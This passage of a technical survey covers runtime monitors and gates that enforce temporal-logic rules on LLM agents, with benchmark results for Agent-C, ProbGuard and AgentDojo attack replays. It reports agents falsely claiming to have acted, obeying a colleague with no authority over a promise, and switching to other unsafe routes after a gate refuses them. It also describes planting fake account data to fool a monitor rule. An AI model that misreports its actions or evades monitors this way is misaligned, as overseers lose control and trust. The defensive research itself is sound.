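If a case can always continue in another session, the joined trace may never end. R2 then behaves as it does on infinite traces, where no violation is ever final. A company that carries obligations over into the next session therefore needs a deadline or a point at which it closes the case.

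Handing over a formula may also not be enough. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, consider an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. A second model takes over after the user has confirmed the choice of invoice and the agent has paid it. The second model must not pay again or switch to another invoice, but it cannot declare success because the receipt has not been sent. In the case of a refund, F confirm ∧ R2 would not prevent a second agent from paying the customer again, because one confirmation would cover both payments.

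The paper's method therefore records both what is fixed and what is still owed. It freezes this record before the second model proposes a plan, because a plan alone does not show what was left out. The plan must cover every recorded obligation before the model may change anything, and an obligation counts as met only when the live system returns a receipt. A check at the end could also detect the unsent receipt, but it could not undo irreversible actions taken in the meantime. The method depends on a complete record, but in an independent audit it recovered 62 of 68 obligations to make lasting changes, and freezing the record cannot restore the six it missed.

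Approvals create obligations too. A session that consists only of *approve* satisfies R1, R2 and R3, although the customer never receives the refund. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, keep a ledger of pending work, which is the actions authorised by the latest decision minus those already completed. They tested three models on 100 cases each, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models left seven of the 300 approvals unfinished and never carried out a rejected action.

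Pausing a session caused many more omissions. In tests of the agent framework CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after the software paused and restored the session. The approvals were still on record, but that was not enough, because the scheduler no longer treated the actions as pending. After a repair to the scheduler's bookkeeping, all 672 ran.

Carrying an obligation over also requires that the agent will run again. In T2, the agent might close the chat with a promise to confirm the refund tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) calls such a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. This is detectable from the agent's configuration as soon as the agent makes the promise. In this report's terms, the promise is permanently violated from the start if the monitor considers only the continuations that the runtime allows.

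Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about their runtime, four open-weight models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also served as the judge. Even with a suitable tool, every model sometimes promised an action without making the call to arrange it.

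A rule can allow for obligations that are still open when a session ends. For example, G(refund → F(confirm ∨ schedule)) lets a session close once the agent has scheduled the confirmation. The scheduled task then needs a monitor that starts with the confirmation pending.

### Deadlines and compensation

Some violations call for a further action. If an agent has paid an unapproved refund, for instance, the company may want it to report the mistake. De Giacomo and colleagues express this as a metaconstraint, which for R1 is

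⟦R1 is permanently violated⟧ → F report

They compare it to what legal theorists call a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises from breaking another one. The formula has a loophole, because a report made before the refund also satisfies it. A second version requires the report to come afterwards. For R1, with one action per step, it can be written in LTLf:

R1 ∨ (¬approve U (refund ∧ X F report))

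On T4, this rule is currently violated until the agent makes the report.

The same construction does not help with R2, because R2 is never permanently violated while steps can still follow, and once the session closes, no steps are left in which to compensate. One solution is to give R2 a deadline. If the agent missed it during the session, a letter of apology could then become due.

Another option is to monitor the whole case, treating each session's `done` as an ordinary step. If the agent issues a refund and then closes the session without confirming it, the rule G(refund → (¬done W confirm)) is permanently violated, and an employee can then be required to write to the customer. If a session crashes, the surrounding software would have to add the `done` event. The employee may also fail to write, so at some point the company must accept a failure as final.

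Metaconstraints can also settle conflicts between rules, such as the one between R2 and the freeze rule. De Giacomo and colleagues give a pattern for specifying which rule takes priority once no continuation can satisfy both. If the company gives the freeze rule priority, the agent must not send the confirmation. R2 then fails when the session ends, and an employee's letter can again compensate for the failure.

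### Cancelling an obligation

The customer might also say that no confirmation is necessary. R2 doesn't distinguish this from the agent forgetting the confirmation, since it is false on a complete trace in both cases. Research on multi-agent systems has a richer vocabulary based on commitments, which are actions that a debtor owes to a creditor once some condition holds.

*Tosca* (2017) describes Cupid, a language that gives commitments a life cycle. In its example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to the customer. If the customer pays within ten time units, delivery becomes due, and the merchant discharges the commitment by shipping within five units of the payment. If the goods don't ship in time, the merchant has violated the commitment. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the commitment expires and the merchant owes nothing.

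Each triggering event creates its own commitment. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) specifies that each commitment has an identifier and fixed details, such as the item and price, and that several can be open at once. Commitments would therefore require a separate confirmation for each refund, which R2 does not.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes more ways for a commitment to end. It is violated if someone verifies that the debtor failed to deliver, cancelled if an authorised party terminates it early, and released if it ends without a recorded violation. It expires if it is still unresolved when its time runs out, a broader use of "expired" than in *Tosca*. Insufficient evidence of completion does not by itself count as a violation, which is sensible when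 an auditor's log is incomplete.

A temporal formula can include a release as an alternative to the confirmation:

G(refund → F(confirm ∨ release))

The agent must not be able to make *release* true by its own decision, because it could then excuse itself from every confirmation. In ContrAgent's terms, *release* belongs to the environment. The customer leaving the chat does not make *release* true.

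Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, study this question in a simulated workplace chat. An agent promises a colleague to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and someone later tries to cancel the promise. By default, only the person who received the promise, or someone that person names, may cancel it. Company policy can extend this right to others, but rank alone is not enough.

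When the instructions included no policy on cancellation, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol wrongly dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after being told to by a colleague other than the one they had promised. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was made to had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later when the promise's condition came true.

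A policy paragraph stating who may cancel a commitment largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but it did not stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled commitments. Having the agent keep its own ledger of commitments stopped four of five models from acting on cancelled ones. For gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to the policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%.

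The software that executes actions must also register the cancellation. In banking tests by Deng, Lu and colleagues, a user cancelled an approved transfer and approved a different one while the session was paused. In four of these runs for each model, the Agno framework executed the old transfer before the new message had been processed.

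## Can a monitor make an agent act, or only stop it?

A verdict alone does not change what an agent does. To prevent a violation of R1 (no refund before approval), a gate must block the unapproved refund in T4 before it runs. The same gate cannot prevent the violation of R2 (every refund is eventually confirmed) in T2, because the agent pays, logs and stops without confirming the refund, which leaves no action to block.

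### What a gate can control

A monitor can easily detect some violations that it cannot prevent. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people may rely on AI systems, points out that a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls and use only information it observes. The system controls an agent's tool calls, but not the user's messages, the results of tools or the passing of time. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes the same distinction in earlier work on security monitors.

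A gate can therefore prevent every violation of a safety rule only if each shortest bad prefix ends with an action it can block. The ban on sending anything after the user revokes access meets this condition. The gate can't stop the user from revoking access, but the violation is complete only when the agent sends something afterward. A rule that the agent must confirm a refund within ten minutes doesn't meet the condition, because the violation is complete when the time runs out. A gate also depends on what it can observe. If a manager approves a refund by phone and nobody records it, a gate for R1 will block a refund that the company wanted.

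### Monitors that can only halt a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and operating-system security kernels work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do later or might have done instead, and Schneider derived three conditions for enforceable policies from this limitation.

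- Each execution must be acceptable or unacceptable by itself. This excludes bans on information flow, since whether one value reveals another depends on how the two vary across many possible executions.
- If a partial execution is unacceptable, the monitor must prohibit it even if a longer one would be acceptable, because the program might stop before it gets there.
- The monitor must reject every unacceptable execution after finitely many steps.

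Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so a halting monitor can enforce nothing else. R2 fails the second condition. The only way to guarantee it is to prohibit refunds altogether, as with an agent that might crash after any action, and that is a stricter rule. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one too, but it also rules out acceptable executions and, in the extreme case, all executions.

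### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker widened the class of enforceable rules by letting the monitor edit the sequence of actions. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) summarises their hierarchy. Truncation automata, which are Schneider's monitors, halt the run. Suppression automata drop individual actions, insertion automata add actions, and edit automata do both. An edit automaton can suppress an action and insert it later, once the outcome is clear. For R2, it would treat T1 as follows.

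| Agent's action | Actions executed | Actions held back |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | none |
| refund | none | refund |
| log | none | refund, log |
| confirm | refund, log, confirm | none |

If the session ends after T2, the refund and the log entry never run. The executed trace is just *approve*, which satisfies R2. The automaton has prevented an unconfirmed refund, but it has not made the agent confirm anything.

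Edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace belongs to such a property if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes do. R2 qualifies because a trace that satisfies it keeps returning to points where no confirmation is pending, and the automaton can release its held actions there. FG ¬refund ("the agent eventually stops paying refunds") does not qualify, because another refund could follow any step. Practical monitors can enforce fewer properties. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can describe. One difficulty is that the list of held actions can grow without limit.

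Holding actions back is also awkward for an LLM agent, which normally reads the result of one call before making the next. An agent that waits for the refund's result will wait forever, because the monitor holds the refund until the agent sends the confirmation. If the agent confirms anyway, it tells the customer that the money has been sent when it hasn't.

### Gates before irreversible actions

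Ray considers gates that cannot delay anything. The gate receives the history of executed actions, the proposed call, and the truth values of a fixed set of predicates. It must immediately allow the call, block it or substitute another. A blocked call leaves no entry in the history. Ray's theorem concerns gates with two properties:

- *Soundness*: whatever the agent proposes, the executed trace complies with the policy.
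- *Transparency*: if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate executes each of them unchanged, at the step at which the agent proposes it.

A gate that blocks everything is sound for any satisfiable safety rule but not transparent, while one that allows everything is transparent but usually unsound. Ray proves that, for any policy that at least one trace satisfies, a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property whose bad prefixes the gate can recognise. Which prefixes a gate can recognise depends on its memory. Ray's gates have a finite number of control states, registers for data, and counters for quantities such as the total sent to each recipient per day. A gate that may run any program can recognise the bad prefixes if some program can decide whether a prefix is bad.

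To enforce a safety rule, the gate runs the rule's automaton and blocks every call that would lead to a permanently violated state. The executed trace never reaches such a state, and the gate never blocks a compliant sequence of proposals.

For the converse, suppose a sound and transparent gate existed for a policy that is not a safety property. Some infinite trace then violates the policy although none of its prefixes is bad. If the agent proposes that trace one action at a time, the proposals at each step also begin a compliant trace. The gate cannot distinguish the two, so transparency forces it to allow each action. It therefore lets the entire violating trace through, which contradicts soundness. Letting the gate decide at random does not help.

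The proof depends on the definition of soundness given above. Ray's formal definition requires only that the executed trace never contain a bad prefix. R2 has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would be sound and transparent for R2 under that definition, and the theorem would be false. The two definitions agree for safety properties on infinite traces, so the error is easy to fix.

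Ray's counterexample has the form of R2: every *pay* is eventually followed by a *confirm*. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must decide at once whether to allow it. If the agent confirms next, the whole run complies, so transparency requires the gate to allow the payment. But the agent may never confirm, and the gate cannot reverse a payment. An edit automaton avoids this dilemma by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Substitution doesn't avoid it, because a different action would alter a compliant run and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

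For sessions that end, if an LTLf rule is not prefix-closed, some complete session satisfies it but has a prefix that does not. A transparent gate must allow every action in that prefix, and the agent can then stop, leaving a session that breaks the rule. Gates can therefore enforce R1 and the lenient R3 (with Xw), but not R2 or the strict R3 (with X).

### Which assumptions could change

The impossibility result for R2 depends on several assumptions that a company may be able to change.

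| Change | How it helps with R2 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system can hold a refund | the gate releases the refund when the agent confirms | the agent must confirm before it has the result |
| The company can reverse a refund | software reverses any unconfirmed refund at the end of the session | the rule must accept a reversal in place of a confirmation |
| The gate may alter compliant runs | the gate replaces each refund with a single call that refunds and confirms | the agent can no longer do the two separately |
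| The gate has a reliable model of the agent | the gate allows a refund only if every possible continuation includes a confirmation | nobody has such a model of an LLM |
| The rule sets a deadline in steps | the gate blocks everything except the confirmation at the last permitted step | the agent can still stop before the deadline |
| The gate can act after the agent has stopped | the gate sends the missing confirmation itself | the gate needs its own access to the tools |

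The last change has the widest effect, because it makes every satisfiable LTLf rule enforceable in a finite session, provided that the gate can perform whatever actions the rule requires. While the agent is working, the gate blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix. This ensures that when the agent stops, some finite sequence of further actions would satisfy the rule, and the gate performs that sequence. The gate is also transparent, because it adds nothing to a trace that already complies.

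The proviso excludes many rules. A gate can send a standard confirmation message, but it can't supply the manager's approval that F approve requires. Even where the gate can act, the shortest sequence that satisfies the formula may not be one anybody would choose.

### How systems pursue missing actions

Most systems for LLM agents leave a missing action to the agent and try to make the agent more likely to take it. The simplest method is to remind the agent of the remaining obligation in a prompt, as ContrAgent does before a session closes. The model may ignore the prompt or act on it incorrectly. TRAC, the monitor of Alamdari and colleagues, also intervenes during a run.

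A gate can also refuse alternatives to a required action. Under G(refund → (¬done W confirm)), it refuses the closing call `done` after a refund until the agent has confirmed. This is a safety rule, so a gate can enforce it fully. But the rule only keeps the agent from closing the session, so an agent that never confirms can go on writing log entries until a step limit stops it.

With substitution, the gate replaces a refused call with a permitted one, such as a request for approval in place of an unapproved refund. Ray proves that this does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies, but it can reduce the loss from wrong refusals. If a gate wrongly refuses a share α of compliant calls, and replacing a call loses at most a fraction ℓ of what blocking it would, the expected loss per compliant call falls from α to at most ℓα, counting the loss from a block as 1.

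Escalating to a human is like substitution, except that a person chooses the replacement action. Ray's guarantee then holds only if that person always chooses an action that keeps the trace from becoming bad, and the theory does not cover people who make mistakes.

A shield in reinforcement learning is a component that restricts a learned policy's actions. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents shields for a class of rules that includes R2. These shields can intervene more aggressively when necessary and otherwise leave the policy free to optimise. They are designed mainly for physical systems controlled by software. A comparable method for LLMs would need the probabilities from which the model draws its next output, and commercial providers generally do not expose all of these.

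### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls as the model generates them. Its rule language has five predicates. The table leaves out most conditions on data and assumes that each step has one call and that P and Q are different tools.

| Predicate | Meaning | LTLf equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | every call to P meets condition c | G(P → c) |
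| Exists | some call to P meets condition c | F(P ∧ c) |
| Before | every call to P comes after some call to Q | ¬P W Q |
| After | a call to Q follows every call to P | G(P → X F Q) |
| Seq | a call to Q follows some call to P | F(P ∧ X F Q) |

Rule writers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". The language has no operator for the next step, so it cannot express R3. Its conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls and the current state of the tools. One rule lets the agent read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

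When the model has produced a complete call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates the trace and all the rules into one first-order formula. The formula also requires the trace to end at some point. The solver Z3 then searches for a way to make the formula true. If it finds one, some finite continuation complies with every rule, and the call can run. The check is therefore anticipatory for the whole rulebook. For example, if the rulebook contained both R2 and the ban on confirmations after an account freeze, Agent-C would refuse to freeze the account while a confirmation was pending. Agent-C also rejects the call if Z3 gives no answer, and the experiments allowed Z3 two minutes. A difficult formula may block a harmless call, but it can't let a violation through.

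With open-weight models, Agent-C controls generation directly. The model produces the tool's name and then one argument at a time, following a grammar. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the finished call fails the check, Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty against repeating the same call. With closed models, it has to resubmit the whole prompt. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, backtracking used up to 40% fewer input tokens and up to 54% fewer output tokens than reprompting.

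If every attempt fails, Agent-C inserts a harmless call named `emit_error`, whose message lists possible reasons for the failure. The model reads this message before its next attempt. In one test, a customer wanted to exchange some items, and the model first tried to open the order without identifying the customer. Agent-C's refusal led the model to look up the customer, as the rule required, and then complete the exchange.

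Agent-C handles open obligations differently. On T3, After(refund, confirm) is unmet, but a confirmation could still follow. Kamath and colleagues call such a trace compliant, which in this report's terms means only that the rule is not permanently violated. The agent may therefore make any call that leaves a confirmation possible.

In the paper's formal model, a plain-text reply ends the run. Agent-C then checks whether the trace satisfies the rules and records *End_safe* if it does or *End_error* if not. T2 would end with *End_error*. Agent-C neither asks for the missing confirmation nor sends one. Its main theorem covers only runs that end with *End_safe*, so for After rules it guarantees that Agent-C correctly reports whether the required action happened, but not that the action happens. Returning the error to the model before closing the session would at least give the agent another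 chance to act.

### What Agent-C achieved

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the user asks for something the policy forbids. They measured utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy, and harm, the share of adversarial tasks in which it carried out the forbidden request. With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every task, and harm was always zero.

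| Model and domain | Policy followed without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C | Harm without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
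| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, as long as the test measures the same rules that Agent-C enforces. The utility figures are more informative, because a gate could also achieve full compliance by blocking everything. Agent-C also usually beat two other guards on utility, although AgentSpec, a rule-based system, reached 38.7% with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, against Agent-C's 35.8%. The checks raised the average time across ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

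The benchmark rules printed in the paper are preconditions and checks on the tools' state, so the results are not evidence about After. Some preconditions also depend on the agent's honesty. For example, the agent must call a tool that records the user's consent before changing an order, but the agent makes that call itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of rules from the policy text, and Qwen3-8B scored the same on the retail tasks with these rules as with the handwritten ones. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, but in the printed example, the generated rule for reading a customer's details accepts any customer ID after any successful email lookup, so an agent that had identified one customer could read another's details. The handwritten rule requires the ID to match the customer the agent has looked up.

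### Acting on a prediction

Agent-C allows a call if a compliant continuation exists, however unlikely the agent is to follow it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely the agent is to stay within the rules. The system first records runs and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. From the recordings, the system estimates the probability of each transition between states, which gives a Markov chain.

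During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. In one example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. For rules that require a response within K steps, it includes a countdown in the state, so that missing the deadline counts as reaching an unsafe state.

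Wang and colleagues tested two interventions on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. One stopped the run, and the other prompted the agent to reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour, but also most useful work. Prompting it at the same threshold preserved far more work, though one run in seven was unsafe. Prompting was still better than stopping the agent at a lenient threshold, which allowed about as many completed tasks but twice as many unsafe runs.

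After a refund, the four verdicts are the same whether the agent nearly always confirms or hardly ever does, a weakness that this kind of prediction could address. But it gives up both soundness and transparency, because it misses some violations and interrupts some runs that would have complied. In separate driving tests, ProbGuard raised false alarms on none of the safe runs at θ = 0.3, 75% of them at θ = 0.5, and all of them at θ = 0.7.

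The estimates are also rough, because each chain came from 30 runs and a formal error bound for the household agent would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The method assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so the probabilities are wrong if the state omits relevant history. The recordings also come from an agent running without interventions, so they may not predict what it does after a warning.

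### When nothing useful is permitted

Schneider showed that halting monitors running side by side enforce the conjunction of their policies. No rule is broken, but the combination can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose one gate enforces the lenient R3, which allows only a log entry as the next action after a refund, and another enforces a lenient one-step deadline, which allows only a confirmation. After a refund, the two gates together block every action, so the agent can only stop, with the refund neither logged nor confirmed.

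Combining the rules in one gate does not help here, because stopping satisfies both lenient rules. If the strict R3 replaces the lenient one, no continuation after a refund satisfies the combined rules, so a gate that checks them together blocks the refund itself. A gate can avoid a dead end only if its rules include what the agent has to accomplish.

A less obvious dead end arises if the gate blocks `done` until the agent has confirmed every refund, and also blocks confirmations after an account freeze. If the agent pays a refund and freezes the account before confirming the refund, it can neither confirm it nor close the session. It can still take other actions, such as writing log entries, so a check for an empty list of options would miss the dead end. Adding the rule F done, which requires the session to close eventually, makes the trace up to the freeze a bad prefix, because no continuation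 can satisfy all the rules. A gate that checks the rules together then blocks the freeze.

Some conflicts between rules can be detected before deployment. Kamath and colleagues point out that if a set of rules is unsatisfiable, even the empty trace fails Agent-C's check. But that check, like ContrAgent's test for conflicts, misses conflicts that appear only after a particular action, such as a refund. A specifier should also test whether the rules are satisfiable together with F refund, and repeat this for each action or combination of actions that the agent is supposed to be able to perform.

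Such tests are not always possible for rules with data. Ray proves that no program can always decide whether a rule set forbids anything when its automaton uses two counters that go both up and down. The problem is in PSPACE for a restricted language in which counters only increase and each condition compares one counter with a constant. This language still covers spending caps, quotas and bans after revocation.

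Even consistent rules can leave an agent stuck if they depend on someone else. Under R1, an agent whose manager never answers can never pay the refund. One remedy is an exit that no rule forbids, such as transferring the case to a person. The rule for closing a session then has to accept it:

G(refund → (¬done W (confirm ∨ transfer)))

An agent may also respond to a refusal by finding another way to do harm. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. The gate blocked 78% of calls. With the gate, successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but five succeeded only with it, because the refusals had changed what the agent did next.

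Dantas and colleagues report a more extreme case, also on τ-bench. Their guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they turned to other unsafe routes. They call this the verifier tax and caution that the finding rests on a single study. Agent-C's higher utility on the same benchmark suggests that this loss is avoidable, at least when the rules are precise preconditions that the agent can satisfy itself.

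## How do messages and tool calls become the propositions of a formula?

A monitor for R1 (no refund before approval) reads only the propositions *approve* and *refund*, not the manager's message or the payment request. Every guarantee so far has assumed that these propositions are true at exactly the right steps. Alamdari and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their soundness theorem for TRAC, which requires a perfect labelling function. If a program wrongly labels a step as *approve*, R1 becomes permanently satisfied, and even a correct monitor will let unapproved refunds through.

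Kekatos and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own program, which recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings. One string was "ack", meant to match tools that acknowledge something, but it also occurs in "slack". The program therefore counted calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and each one switched off every rule for the rest of the run. After they corrected this, the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack recordings rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

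### Fixed tests and language-model labels

The simplest labels come from fixed tests on what the software records. Xiao and colleagues build ContrAgent's rules from a list of such tests, which check, for example, whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, and whether a counter is within a limit. These tests always give the same answer for the same trace, and they can be very accurate when a rule depends only on tool calls. In 5,435 recorded sessions that broke a company procedure, correcting the most influential label raised ContrAgent's detection rate only from 75.1% to 75.4%. Almost all the remaining misses came from gaps in the rules.

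A test on a tool call can't check whether a message to the customer is true or a greeting is warm. ContrAgent follows a value through a session by looking for matching text, so it can also miss information that the model has reworded. Some rules depend on facts that don't appear in the calls, such as an entry in the company's database.

A language model can label free text, but it makes mistakes. Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately several models did this in three simulated environments. Accuracy was 98% to 99% for science experiments, 87% to 99% for cooking, and 77% to 79% for loading and delivering packages by truck. In the truck environment, the largest models did no better than the small ones. One possible reason is that the prompt covers a single action, while some of the truck rules depend on which storage areas are free. Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function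 over the whole history because one message may contain only part of the information needed to evaluate a proposition.

A proposition can also leave too much to the labeller. If *improper refund* were a proposition, the rule could be G ¬improper-refund, but the labelling model would have to work out the order of events itself. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes such propositions from its monitor, which detects attempts to talk a chatbot into giving harmful help. Its 15 propositions are meant to be observations, such as "the user asks for steps" or "the reply effectively refuses", and only the formula combines them into a violation. Each label links to the text that triggered it, so a reviewer can check it. The distinction between observation and judgement is not sharp, though, because the proposition "the user pursues a harmful objective" is already a judgement.

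### Deciding what goes into the trace

Labeling the steps first requires deciding what counts as a step. In ContrAgent, each agent action is one step, and a tool's result is added to the step of the call that produced it, so X refers to the agent's next action. In SpecGuard, a step is a user message and the reply, so X refers to the next exchange.

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) lets the user choose which event starts a new step. In its example, three agents pass control to one another, and each tool call is a step. One rule requires that once control returns to the weather agent, the next event is a weather lookup or another transfer. In a recorded session, the weather agent asked which city the user meant before looking up the weather, and the session complied with the rule only because messages were not steps.

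The mapping must also specify whether a blocked call counts as the action it proposed. Suppose the agent proposes a refund, a gate blocks it, and the agent then carries out T1 (approve, refund, log, confirm). If the blocked proposal counts as *refund*, R1 is permanently violated at the first step, even though no money has moved. ContrAgent removes blocked calls from the trace, which leaves T1, so R1 is permanently satisfied at the approval. A company that also wants to limit how often an agent attempts forbidden refunds needs a separate counter for blocked calls.

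The timing of results matters too, because a gate has to allow or block a call before the result exists. If *refund* is true as soon as the agent calls the payment tool, R2 (every refund is eventually confirmed) requires a confirmation even when the payment fails. If *refund* is true only after a successful payment, a gate for R1 acts too late. R1 therefore needs a proposition for the call, and R2 needs one for its success. Likewise, *approve* should mean that the manager agreed, not just that the agent asked. ContrAgent checks conditions on a result before passing it to the agent, so it can withhold the result but can't undo what the tool has done.

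With several agents, the order of events may be unclear. Suppose one agent obtains the approval while another pays the refund, and each keeps its own log. If the second agent waited for a message from the first, the approval came first. Without such a message or reliable clocks, a program that merges the logs has to choose an order, and its choice can determine the verdict on R1, though not on F approve. A safer method is to run the monitor on every order consistent with the known dependencies and report a final verdict only if it is the same for all of them.

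### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much temporal rules can detect in recordings researchers already share. They used three collections: the STAC attack chains; AgentDojo, in which text planted in emails and other tool results tries to redirect an agent; and R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. For AgentDojo, they mainly analysed runs of GPT-4o without a defence.

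They wrote five generic rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending data to others;
- operating a device or changing its configuration.

The first rule, for example, is G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)), where O means "now or earlier". A program assigned tools to these classes by keywords in their names. The monitor MonPoly then checked the STAC recordings, and the researchers' own program applied the same rules to the other two collections.

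| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The STAC figure counts chains in which a rule flagged the final, harmful action. The low R-Judge figure is unsurprising because most of the unsafe records in R-Judge are harmful because of what a message says, which these rules don't examine. The 95% confidence interval for benign AgentDojo runs is 22.0% to 37.8%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could select sessions for human review but should not block actions automatically.

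The AgentDojo averages combine very different results from different kinds of task. In banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, since a banking agent's job includes making payments. In travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. A run counts as flagged if it breaks a rule at any point, so some detected attacks may have been flagged because of the user's legitimate task. The first flag came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, typically by one call, and at that call in another 17.7%.

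### Why the history made little difference

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an approval, so O approved is always false and the rule about destructive actions reduces to G ¬destructive. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword filter with no memory would give the same verdicts. Only six of the 483 STAC chains and two of the 571 R-Judge records contain an explicit approval.

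More accurate labels would not have solved this. The keyword program correctly labelled 47 of the 54 tools that the researchers had classified by hand. Correcting its errors raised the share of AgentDojo attacks flagged from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it raised the share of benign runs flagged even more, from 29.3% to 43.9%. Two other monitors, one formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the formula correctly, but not that the labels are right, because all three monitors used the same labels.

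The approvals are missing because of how the benchmarks work. AgentDojo gives the user a single message at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC has several user messages per chain, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only three chains. In contrast, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. Approvals can therefore be recorded, though in τ-bench they appear in the user's messages and not in tool names. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

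None of the three attack collections has real timestamps either. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to show what timestamps would add. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same action after 48 hours.

### Rules that use the history, and attacks on it

AgentDojo does record some useful history, including where an agent may have found a payee's details. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about payments with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. In banking tasks, this reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0% and the share of attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 benign runs, but across many models the change removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign runs and added none.

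The new rule depends on text an attacker may be able to influence. When the researchers planted a single line resembling account data, 94% of the flagged banking runs were no longer flagged. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of cases. They then made the proposition "known payee" true only if the payee's details came from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. After this change, the planted lines had no effect, and the results on the original recordings stayed the same. This protection would fail if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

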